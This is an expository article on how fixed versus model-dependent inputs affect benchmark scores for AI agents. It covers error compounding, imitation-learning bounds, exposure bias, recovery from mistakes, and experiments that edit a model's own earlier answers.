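# Fixed and model-dependent test inputs in the evaluation of AI agents

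## Fixed test inputs and inputs that depend on the model

A language model is a program that reads text and produces text in reply. Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For years, most benchmarks were lists of questions. Every model read the same questions, and the tester counted the right answers. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, for instance by searching websites, editing files or writing to customers. What an agent reads at each step depends partly on what it did before. A test with fixed inputs leaves out this dependence, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

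### An agent that misreads a date

Suppose a customer asks a booking agent for a flight to Lisbon on 03/04, meaning 3 April. The agent reads this as 4 March, searches for flights on that day and finds two expensive connecting flights. It tells the customer that the direct flights have sold out and offers the cheaper connection. The customer accepts, and the agent books it. The agent's only mistake was misreading the date. Offering the cheaper connection was a sensible response to the search results, but the agent got those results because it had searched for the wrong day.

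The model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output: the instructions, the customer's messages, the search results and any stored notes. The history is the part of the context that records earlier turns and steps. The trajectory is the full sequence of inputs and outputs in one run, here from the first message to the reservation. The scaffold, which many authors call the "harness", is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a language model as the pair of model and harness, working in a closed loop with an environment. On their account, the harness assembles the context from instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory records while the agent runs, so what the model reads depends partly on the scaffold.

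Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the Lisbon case, the reservation exists but is for the wrong day.

In a static test of the same model, the tester takes a recorded conversation in which a human clerk searched for 3 April, cuts it off after the search results and asks the model for the next message. The model picks the right flight. Even if it did so a thousand times, the tester would not know how it behaves after misreading a date, because the recording doesn't contain that mistake.

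### The two quantities

A static test averages the score of the next output over a fixed set of histories:

$$S(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_i)}\big[\,q(h_i, a)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ (the "policy") is the model under test, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output. The tester has prepared $N$ histories, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th. An output $a$ is either a message or an action such as a search, and $q(h_i, a)$ is its score after $h_i$, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the outputs the model might produce, since it can answer differently on different tries.

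Deployment averages over whole trajectories that the model itself generates. In the notation of Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the quantity is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ is the total reward it earns (for the booking agent, 1 if the right reservation exists at the end and 0 otherwise), and $p_\pi$ gives the probability of each trajectory when $\pi$ is doing the work. If one sums over the hidden state of the environment, which Liu and colleagues carry explicitly, that probability is

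$$p_\pi(\tau) = \mu(o_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The run has $T$ steps. At step $t$ the model receives an observation $o_t$, such as a web page, and produces an output $a_t$. The history $h_t$ is $(o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The factor $\mu(o_1)$ is the probability of the first observation, and $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the environment returns $o_{t+1}$ after history $h_t$ and output $a_t$.

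The history $h_t$ includes the model's earlier outputs $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$, so changing the model changes both which histories arise and how the model responds to them. In the formula for $S$, the histories are fixed. When $T = 1$, the only input is the opening one, so both approaches give the same score if the questions are representative and the scoring rule is the same.

A direct comparison of $S$ with $J$ is confounded because one scores single outputs and the other scores whole runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), which predates language-model agents, offers a cleaner comparison. It studies programs that learn to copy an expert, for example at steering a car in a racing game. In the paper, $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of situations the expert meets, and $d_\pi$ is the distribution the learner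 meets when it drives. The same per-step error can be averaged under either distribution. Ordinary training minimises the error under $d_{\pi^*}$, but performance on the track depends on $d_\pi$.

In an invented example, model A gives the right next output on 95% of histories with the correct date and 40% of histories with a misread date. For model B, the figures are 93% and 85%. A scores two points higher than B on a static test that contains only correct dates. But if a fifth of the histories in each model's own runs contain a misread date, B scores about 91% and A scores 84%, though only the mix of histories has changed.

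Could a tester correct for the mix with arithmetic? In principle, yes. Let $\pi_b$ be the model that produced some logged runs and $\pi_e$ the model to be evaluated. For each step $t$ of a logged run, let $r_t$ be the probability that $\pi_e$ gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that $\pi_b$ gives to it. When the tester divides the probability of the whole run under $\pi_e$ by its probability under $\pi_b$, the environment's factors cancel, which leaves

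$$\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_T$$

and the tester could weight each logged run by that product. The trouble, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that the weights grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the run gets a weight of about a million, and an estimate built on such weights rests on a handful of runs.

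Static scores can also go wrong because testers often score the next output by comparing it with what an expert did. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026), on training small agents from a larger model's demonstrations, uses such a measure, called "open-loop agreement", and notes that a different action may still advance the task. An agent that checks the customer's calendar before searching would lose marks if the expert did not. Anyone who compares a static score with a live one has to separate this scoring problem from the problem of whose history the model reads.

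### Degrees of dependence

Tests at the fixed end of the range consist of a single question and end when the model answers, as in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Even here, part of the input comes from the model, because a language model reads its own earlier words as it writes an answer. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of memorised symbol sequences, distinguishes tests where the preceding symbols come from the true sequence from tests where they come from the model's own output. For agents, the more useful unit is a whole message or action.

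Another kind of fixed input is a multi-turn history written in advance. For *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) had human annotators play both user and agent in 109 conversations. They then cut each conversation at every point where the agent calls a function (sends a structured request to outside software), which gave 506 test items. The model reads everything up to the cut and must produce the call. It may read ten turns of dialogue that it didn't write, and every turn in this "gold" history is correct. When a request needs several calls in a row, the model gets the correct earlier calls and their results before it attempts the next one.

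Alkhouli and colleagues chose gold histories after weighing two alternatives. A program that plays the user would let conversations take different courses, but its errors could obscure the model's performance. Fixing the user's messages while keeping the model's own replies penalises any model that leaves the expected path. Gold histories isolate the model's behaviour at each turn and allow direct comparison with a labelled answer. The team also noticed a drawback in its results, where Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations, possibly because the correct history served as worked examples.

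A third arrangement fixes only the starting point. In SWE-bench Verified, every agent receives the same software repository and bug report, and the runs diverge once the agents issue different commands. Even a fixed environment can give different models different inputs. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, contrast BrowseComp, where agents search the changing live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, where they search a fixed collection of documents. The fixed collection makes the test repeatable, but two models can still have different contexts because different queries can return different documents.

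Inputs depend most on the model in long tasks, where the agent keeps stored memory or builds on code it wrote earlier. *CTXAgent* (2026) combines coding and science tasks into sessions of 35 or 36 turns. Some later turns require the agent to recall the name of a function written for an earlier step. In other items, the agent prints a file containing a random identifier and the test software then deletes the file, so only the conversation holds the value. Whether the agent can still produce it depends on what remains in its context. Code the agent has written also carries over, but in files, so an awkward early design choice becomes part of the input to later work.

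### The other meaning of "dynamic"

Authors use "dynamic benchmark" for two unrelated properties. The one relevant here is responsiveness, meaning that the user, tester or environment reacts to what the model does. *TRACE Bench* (2026), which classifies tests of role-play, notes that a program can generate the items in a static test, as long as they do not react to the model.

The other property is freshness. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that models took until 2023 to reach 80% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test from 2020, but only about a year to do so on GPQA, from late 2023. Part of such gains may come from models having met the questions during training, so some testers rewrite old questions or generate new ones from current events. This deals with memorisation, but the context is still static, because the model reads a prepared question and nothing reacts to its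 reply. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes this complaint about "live" benchmarks that are only updated periodically. SWE-bench Verified, conversely, responds to every command, but its tasks are old and public, so a model may well have seen the solutions.

*JudgeAgent* falls between fixed and model-dependent inputs. It grades the model on a batch of three questions and uses the result to set the next questions at an easy, medium or hard level, for up to three rounds. The model's answers affect what it reads next only through the tester's choice of questions. A wrong answer can lead to an easier question, but it does not leave behind an error, such as a wrong reservation, that the model then has to deal with.

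### Which benchmarks are static in 2026

Agents are now tested on tasks whose inputs depend on what the model does, so complaints that the field tests them on exam questions are out of date. All the benchmarks that Anthropic describes for agents work this way: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench for coding, WebArena and OSWorld for computer use, and τ²-Bench for customer service, where a second model plays the customer. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) count more than 200 new suites since 2024 for agents, tool use and long tasks. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found 13 largely saturated, including GPQA Diamond, with the best models scoring above 90%.

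Their project also shows that whether a test is static depends more on how it is run than on its questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult expert questions, and in its original form the model reads a question and answers it. The Harbor version uses the same questions but lets an agent use tools, write files and run programs before it answers, so the contexts depend on the model.

The argument against static context properly applies to the more specialised tests that still use it, some of which matter a good deal for agents. Memory tests are the clearest case. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks of conversational memory, including LoCoMo, LongMemEval and PersonaMem, and classifies all seven as static because the assistant answers questions about long conversations it took no part in. Turn-by-turn tests of function calling, such as CONFETTI,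 and tests that compare an agent's next action with an expert's also use static context.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong claim is that static inputs cannot capture how an agent behaves. Cheng and colleagues nearly make this claim, writing that testing on borrowed conversations "fails to capture the assistant's true interactive nature". Guo and colleagues call the mismatch between static benchmarks and agent tasks structural.

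The formulas show that $S$ and $J$ are different quantities, but they don't imply that $S$ carries little information about $J$. *PACE* (2026) argues the opposite, that a well-chosen subset of items from cheaper tests may predict an agent's score, because those tests already measure the planning, code generation and verification needed to fix software bugs. Deployment data also provide some support for static prediction. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a method that has a new model continue recorded conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in misbehaviour rates. The Harbor results provide little evidence about static scores. A single shared factor explains most of the variation in scores across the 54 benchmarks, but every run used an agent scaffold, even on benchmarks that were originally question lists.

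The weak claim is that static inputs can mislead, by an amount that has to be measured for each use. Bousetouane (2026) holds a similar view in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, that static benchmarks remain useful reference points but do not fully capture an agent's reliability. Anyone who makes the weak claim has to find out how far static results differ from the agent's actual reliability, in which direction, and whether the difference changes the ranking of models.

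The AMemGym experiment does this for memory, and its results fit the weak claim better than the strong one. A simulated user reveals facts over a long series of conversations, and some of the facts change along the way. The assistant then answers questions that depend on them. The memory score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect access to the facts. Each assistant took the test twice, once after holding the conversations itself (an on-policy history) and once after reading conversations that GPT-4.1 had held (an off-policy history for every other model). The ranking of the eight plain language models stayed mostly the same. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from 0.269 to 0.204 and from third place to fifth with GPT-4.1's conversations, while three models did slightly better with them. GPT-4.1 scored 0.244 both times, as expected, because both histories were its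 own.

The ranking of ten memory designs, all built on the same model, changed more than the ranking of the plain models. The design that ranked first when it held its own conversations, at 0.291, scored 0.253 on the borrowed ones and dropped to fourth, so a developer relying on the static version would have picked a different design. Some of the changes in rank may be noise, because neighbouring designs sometimes differ by only 0.001. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the memory designs' ranking changed more because what a memory system stores is closely tied to how its own conversations go.

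## How small errors change the inputs that follow

In the example of the misread dates, the share of histories containing the mistake was fixed at a fifth for each model. In a real run, that share depends on how often the model makes the mistake and how often it then corrects it. A test on clean histories measures only how often the model makes the mistake.

### Compounding without repair

The simplest calculation makes two assumptions: the model gets every step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single mistake sinks the task. The chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$:

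$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success ($s = 0.5$), a model with 98% accuracy per step can complete about 34 steps, one with 99% about 69, and one with 99.5% about 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so a gain of one point on a static test can double the length of task an agent can handle. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. If nine runs in ten have to succeed, the model with 99% accuracy can complete only about ten steps.

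Under these assumptions, fixed inputs are enough to predict an agent's success rate. Any run that has not yet failed has a clean history, so only the accuracy on clean histories, $p$, matters, and the success rate over $t$ steps is $p^t$. Any case for live tests must therefore rest on ways the assumptions fail.

Some steps matter more than others. A well-known pessimistic argument applies the formula to single tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, then $(1-e)^n$ approaches zero as the output gets longer, so long outputs are almost sure to fail. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that reliability instead depends on a few decision points. If the number of those points stops growing as the text gets longer, the risk stops growing too. The booking agent's choice of date is such a point, but most of the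 wording of its messages is not.

### Error rates that change along the way

The assumption of a constant error rate has had a mixed record with agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it explained results on a suite of research-engineering tasks quite well. The rate there is the chance of failing per minute that a human would need for the task, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. With $H$ for the half-life and $\ell$ for the length of the task, the curve is

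$$\text{success rate} = 2^{-(\ell/H)^k}$$

A value of $k = 1$ gives a constant failure rate. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents are around 0.6, and the figure for humans is about 0.37. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, a constant rate predicts 6% success on a four-hour task, while $k = 0.6$ predicts 20%. On very short tasks, the constant rate gives the higher prediction. It predicts at least 99% reliability on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while the Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ does so only up to 3 seconds. Ord warns that the data can't determine reliability on such short tasks, because another curve that fits slightly better gives a 99% length about twenty times as long.

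The falling curve does not necessarily mean that an agent gets safer as it goes along, because the curve compares different tasks. If some tasks are risky in every minute and others are easy throughout, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average failure rate then falls with length although no single run becomes safer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the average risk among runs that have survived so far from the risk given one particular history.

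When the steps are all alike, the trend reverses. In the repetitive prediction tasks of *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy over a whole sequence is nearly perfect at short lengths, then drops faster than it would with a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues also find that accuracy per turn declines over a long run of simple additions. They attribute part of the decline to the model's own earlier errors, though interpreting this result requires a closer look at how they edited the history. The theory of why earlier errors should matter predates language-model agents.

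### What an expert's recordings leave out

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, work out how much worse than the expert a learner like the one in the racing game can do. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations the expert meets. This $\varepsilon$ is a static score. Let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write $C$ for the expected total cost. Then

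$$C(\text{learner}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance that the learner makes a mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that the expert never encountered and so never demonstrated how to handle. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss on each of up to $T$ remaining steps. Multiplying the probability of a mistake by this number of steps gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

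This is an upper limit, but some tasks do show quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for one such task, due to Kääriäinen, and a toy task reproduces it. A program writes a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol should repeat the one before, and it miscopies 1% of the time. In a static test, where the tester always supplies the correct previous symbol, the program makes 0.2 mistakes on average in 20 steps. In a live run, where it reads its own output, a miscopy makes every later symbol wrong until another miscopy flips it back, and the average rises to 1.9. Over 40 steps, the average doubles to 0.4 in the static test and more than triples to 6.4 in the live run.

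A static error rate alone doesn't determine how many mistakes an agent will make per run. An agent with a 1% error rate over 50 steps might average half a mistake per run if errors don't accumulate, while the bound allows an average of up to 25.

Knowing how much damage one mistake can do narrows the range. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the booking agent searches for the wrong day, the expert needs one more search, so $u$ is about 1. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket, every later step may be wasted, and $u$ can approach $T$. For a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. When $u$ is small, this bound grows in proportion to the task's length.

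The difficulty is getting a low error rate in those situations, since the expert's recordings don't contain them. The method that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects them:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner do the task, so that its own mistakes decide which situations come up.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
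4. Train a new learner on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the learner that does best in validation.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single learner could have reached over the situations from all $N$ rounds. However, $\varepsilon_N$ may well be larger than the original $\varepsilon$, because the new data include bad situations that a competent expert avoids. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ is close to $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

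Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, use DAgger to train agents that fix software bugs. At each turn, either the small student model or a larger teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher supplies the training answer either way. The teacher acts less often as training goes on. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters score 27.3% and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best rival training method. Because that rival also trained on the student's own runs, the margin doesn't isolate the value of the student seeing its own mistakes.

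*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a different training objective can avoid the quadratic bound. The older analysis counts disagreements with the expert. Language models normally train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what the expert did. With that loss, the learner's gap to the expert grows at most in proportion to $T$, even if the learner never sees its own mistakes. This result requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner could in principle represent the expert exactly, and that it uses one shared rule for all time steps. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with the length of the task.

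The condition that the learner can represent the expert matters a great deal. Rohatgi and Block (2025) drop it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and ask how close next-token training comes to the best model available to the learner. Without the condition, the shortfall grows with sequence length, and they prove that no objective of this general kind avoids it. This result probably applies to a small model that copies a much larger one, because the small model may be unable to represent the larger one.

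### Exposure bias and the dispute over its size

Researchers who work on text generation call the same problem exposure bias. In ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, a model predicts the next word of a text that somebody else wrote, so the words before it are always the correct ones. When people use the model, it continues its own text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is a form of imitation from recordings and applies the same bounds to it, so total error lies between $T\varepsilon$, when errors do not accumulate, and $T^2\varepsilon$.

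Researchers have disputed the size of the effect in practice since at least 2019. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model trained on Wikipedia articles either real text or its own text to continue, and compared the quality of the continuations. Real text improved quality by about 1% on automatic measures. Human raters saw a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text. If errors accumulated, the gap should have widened as the preceding text grew from 20 to 60 words, but it did not. Shuffling the words of the real text did make the continuations worse, but the model gradually returned to more normal prose as it kept writing, an ability they call self-recovery.

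Arora and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They let the smallest GPT-2 model write passages of up to 512 tokens and scored each step against a version of GPT-2 they had tuned on Wikipedia text. Accumulated error grew almost in proportion to the square of the passage's length. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it made 61% more errors than it would have without accumulation. Sampling randomly from the model's probabilities lowered the excess to 39%, and sampling with more randomness lowered it to 25%. Perplexity, the usual static measure of a language model, correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on correct text (0.9997) but only loosely with the error in the model's own text (0.40).

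The disagreement comes partly from differences in set-up. He's team sampled at random and used short passages, while the largest effects in Arora's experiments come from long passages without random sampling, where GPT-2 tends to get stuck repeating a sentence. The measures also differ, and Arora's has a weakness because the reference model used to score the strange passages was trained on little text like them. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes a similar problem in training reasoning models, where a teacher's guidance becomes unreliable once the student's text has strayed too far. The expert in DAgger may be unreliable for the same reason.

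The size of the effect also varies in newer results. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), a small model for text and images drifts further from its teacher on its own text than on correct text, and the gap widens with length. In *S²LMR* (2026), a system that looks up passages in several steps, the mismatch between training and use did little harm, and training on the system's own noisy earlier choices did more harm than good in long contexts. Many current agents have also had reinforcement learning on their own runs, which, as Li and colleagues note, removes that mismatch. A percentage measured on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about them, and it seems safer to treat the size of the effect as a property of each model and task.

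### How the less accurate model can win

He's self-recovery and the constant $u$ both concern what happens after a mistake, and a small model of two agents shows how much can depend on it. Call a context clean if it contains no uncorrected mistake, and spoiled if it does. At each step, an agent in a clean context makes a mistake with probability $q$, which spoils the context. An agent in a spoiled context repairs it with probability $r$. Let $c$ be the long-run share of steps that start from a clean context. In the long run, contexts must become spoiled as often as they get repaired:

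$$c\,q = (1-c)\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{r}{q+r}$$

If $g$ is the accuracy in spoiled contexts, the long-run accuracy is

$$c\,(1-q) + (1-c)\,g$$

Agent A rarely makes errors but seldom detects the ones it makes. Agent B makes errors twice as often and usually recovers quickly. Both are right half the time in spoiled contexts, so $g = 0.5$ for each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
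| Error rate in clean contexts ($q$) | 2% | 4% |
| Repair rate per step ($r$) | 5% | 50% |
| Accuracy on clean histories | 98% | 96% |
| Long-run share of clean contexts ($c$) | 71% | 93% |
| Long-run accuracy | 84% | 93% |

A scores two points higher than B in a static test on clean histories, but B scores eight or nine points higher in a long run. Because both agents start with clean histories, B becomes more accurate than A only at the eighth step, and its total of correct steps overtakes A's only in runs of 15 steps or more. A would still score higher in a live test with ten-step tasks.

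The result also depends on how the tester grades. If only flawless runs count, repairing errors doesn't help, and A does better at every length. Over 34 steps, A has a 50% chance of a perfect run and B has a 25% chance. B does better when the tester scores the share of correct steps or checks whether the final state is correct.

With the other numbers held fixed, B stays ahead as long as accuracy in spoiled contexts is below about 89%. Above that, old mistakes hardly interfere with later steps, and the static ranking is right. B also stays ahead with a lower repair rate than the one in the table, provided it is above about 12% per step.

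Repair is not always possible. Wang and colleagues analyse a similar chain with an added state for irreversible failure. In their example, 3% of clean steps introduce an error, and each step in a contaminated state has a 5% chance of ending the run for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% when each contaminated step has a 25% chance of repair. Even with repair, every run eventually fails, so this chain has no settled long-run accuracy of the kind shown in the table.

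The constant repair rate is probably the least realistic assumption. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that use computers and websites. On the computer-use tasks, the median recovery took two steps, but the slowest took 78. With a constant repair rate and a median of two steps, a 78-step recovery would practically never happen. Agents seem to fix some mistakes almost at once and others only after many steps.

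The agents in these data also differ in how well they recover. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Kimi and Sonnet 4.5 slightly resemble A and B, as Kimi made fewer errors per run (0.8 against 1.0) but recovered from a smaller share of them. The difference in recovery was too small to reverse the order, and Kimi still ended up with slightly fewer unrepaired errors, about 0.31 per run against 0.35. A reversal is a real possibility, but these three agents don't provide an example of it.

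Failed runs can make recovery from errors look rarer than it is. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failures of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error was already in the record before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any of the runs removed the faulty state. This last result is almost true by definition, because the annotator looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The sample also excluded runs in which an agent repaired its mistake and succeeded.

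Estimating $r$ for a real agent also requires care with the scoring rule. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of tool calls in which each call turns one number into another by a hidden formula. At a depth of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right after a correct history and 18% in its own runs. Across all models, none of the 869 calls after an error matched the reference answer. This result is not evidence about the models, because a model holding a wrong number has no way to work out the reference values and would score zero however hard it tried to recover.

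They then rescored the saved answers by checking whether each call was right given the number the model had. The booking agent was right in this sense when it offered the cheaper connection. On this measure, an earlier error lowered accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for a second small model, with wide margins of uncertainty. Exact matching had shown a loss of 100%. The rescoring estimates $g$ but not $r$, because the model cannot get back to the right number in those chains. To measure repair, a tester needs tasks in which the agent can undo its actions.

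## Experiments that edit a model's own earlier answers

In the two-agent example, both agents were right half the time after an uncorrected mistake. That figure was an assumption, and for a real model someone has to measure it. Comparing the turns that follow a mistake with the turns that don't is a poor method, because models make more mistakes on hard problems, and the next turn of a hard problem is likely to be hard too. Experimenters instead keep the task fixed and rewrite the model's past turns. With $h$ for the original history and $h'$ for the edited one, they estimate

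$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h')}\big[\,q(a)\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,q(a)\,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $q(a)$ is the score of its next answer. Only the history differs between the two terms, so $\Delta$ is the effect of the edit.

A prefill is text that a tester puts into the model's own turns as if the model had written it. It can be one changed number or a whole invented conversation, and it may be unlike anything the model would write.

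### Wrong totals in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues give the model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models get the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this experiment, has made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

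The decline in accuracy per turn over a long run could come from the growing length of the context or from the wrong totals that accumulate in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and set the share that were wrong. With no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the contexts were about equally long. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

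Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but all three got worse as the injected error rate rose. A tester who used only error-free histories would have concluded that these models could do the task reliably for 100 turns.

As in the rescored chains of tool calls, a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The rule, as written, would penalise a model that noticed the error and returned to the true total, but such corrections can hardly explain the decline. When they must answer without writing out their reasoning, even the largest of these models fail to add more than about six numbers in one turn, so they could not have recomputed a total from a hundred numbers.

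A wrong number in the history can also do harm without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and required each answer to include a count of the records so far. The model read its own past answers throughout and made no counting error in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, at about step 100, Serval raised the count in one of the model's past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When every later message included a line stating the true count, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

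The two experiments measure different parts of the two-agent model. The injected errors in the running sum lower $g$, the accuracy in spoiled contexts. In Serval's ledger, the model keeps adding 1 correctly, so $g$ barely changes, but the repair rate $r$ is zero without outside help. This is weak evidence about self-correction in general, because the task required the model to carry the previous number forward.

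Serval also found that text the model did not write could make it lose count. The model lost count in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps when a block of irrelevant prose and codes came before each message, and in none without the block. Repeating the true count before every message prevented all of these failures, while neutral text of the same length did not. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. In eight of 15 runs, the model then kept the right count for at least five steps, but in four of those eight it later lost count again. These results suggest that a model's decline over a long run should not be blamed entirely on its own errors.

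### Reasoning before answering

Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that use thinking, meaning they have learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every past answer in the history was wrong. Asking other models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Telling models to check their earlier totals helped the Gemma 3 models until the checks filled their context, but it barely helped the thinking models because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

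Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking might help. Training by reward may make a model aim for the right result instead of the most likely continuation of the text. The software also deletes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model starts each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting whole old turns also helped a model without thinking, but that remedy relies on the running-sum task requiring only the latest total.

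An old answer is harder to ignore when it concerns the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two failed solutions and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. On most tasks, scores fell by 10 to 20%. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, adding one failed solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 52% to 19%, GPT-5's from 87.5% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are uncertain because the problem sets are small, and on 16 problems from another competition GPT-5 scored about one point higher with a failed solution than without one.

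Telling the models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not restore their scores. Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because its solutions can be compared by the order and type of their operations. Attempts made after seeing the failed solution resembled it more closely than attempts made without it. The models apparently reused the failed approach even when they rejected its answer.

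The failed solutions came from a few strong open models, so most of the 11 models were given another model's work. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, read its own solution, wrote a new one, and repeated this several times. Its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote among independent attempts by the same model became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

A wrong answer in a model's history lowers its accuracy more when it is repeated. In *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), the user asks the same question several times, and a prefilled assistant turn gives the same wrong answer each time, before the user asks once more. With such histories, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy on 43 spatial reasoning problems, and 36% on coding problems after five wrong turns. Gemini's accuracy fell on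 the spatial problems even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. Three small open models lost 10% to 42% on multiple-choice tests after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five.

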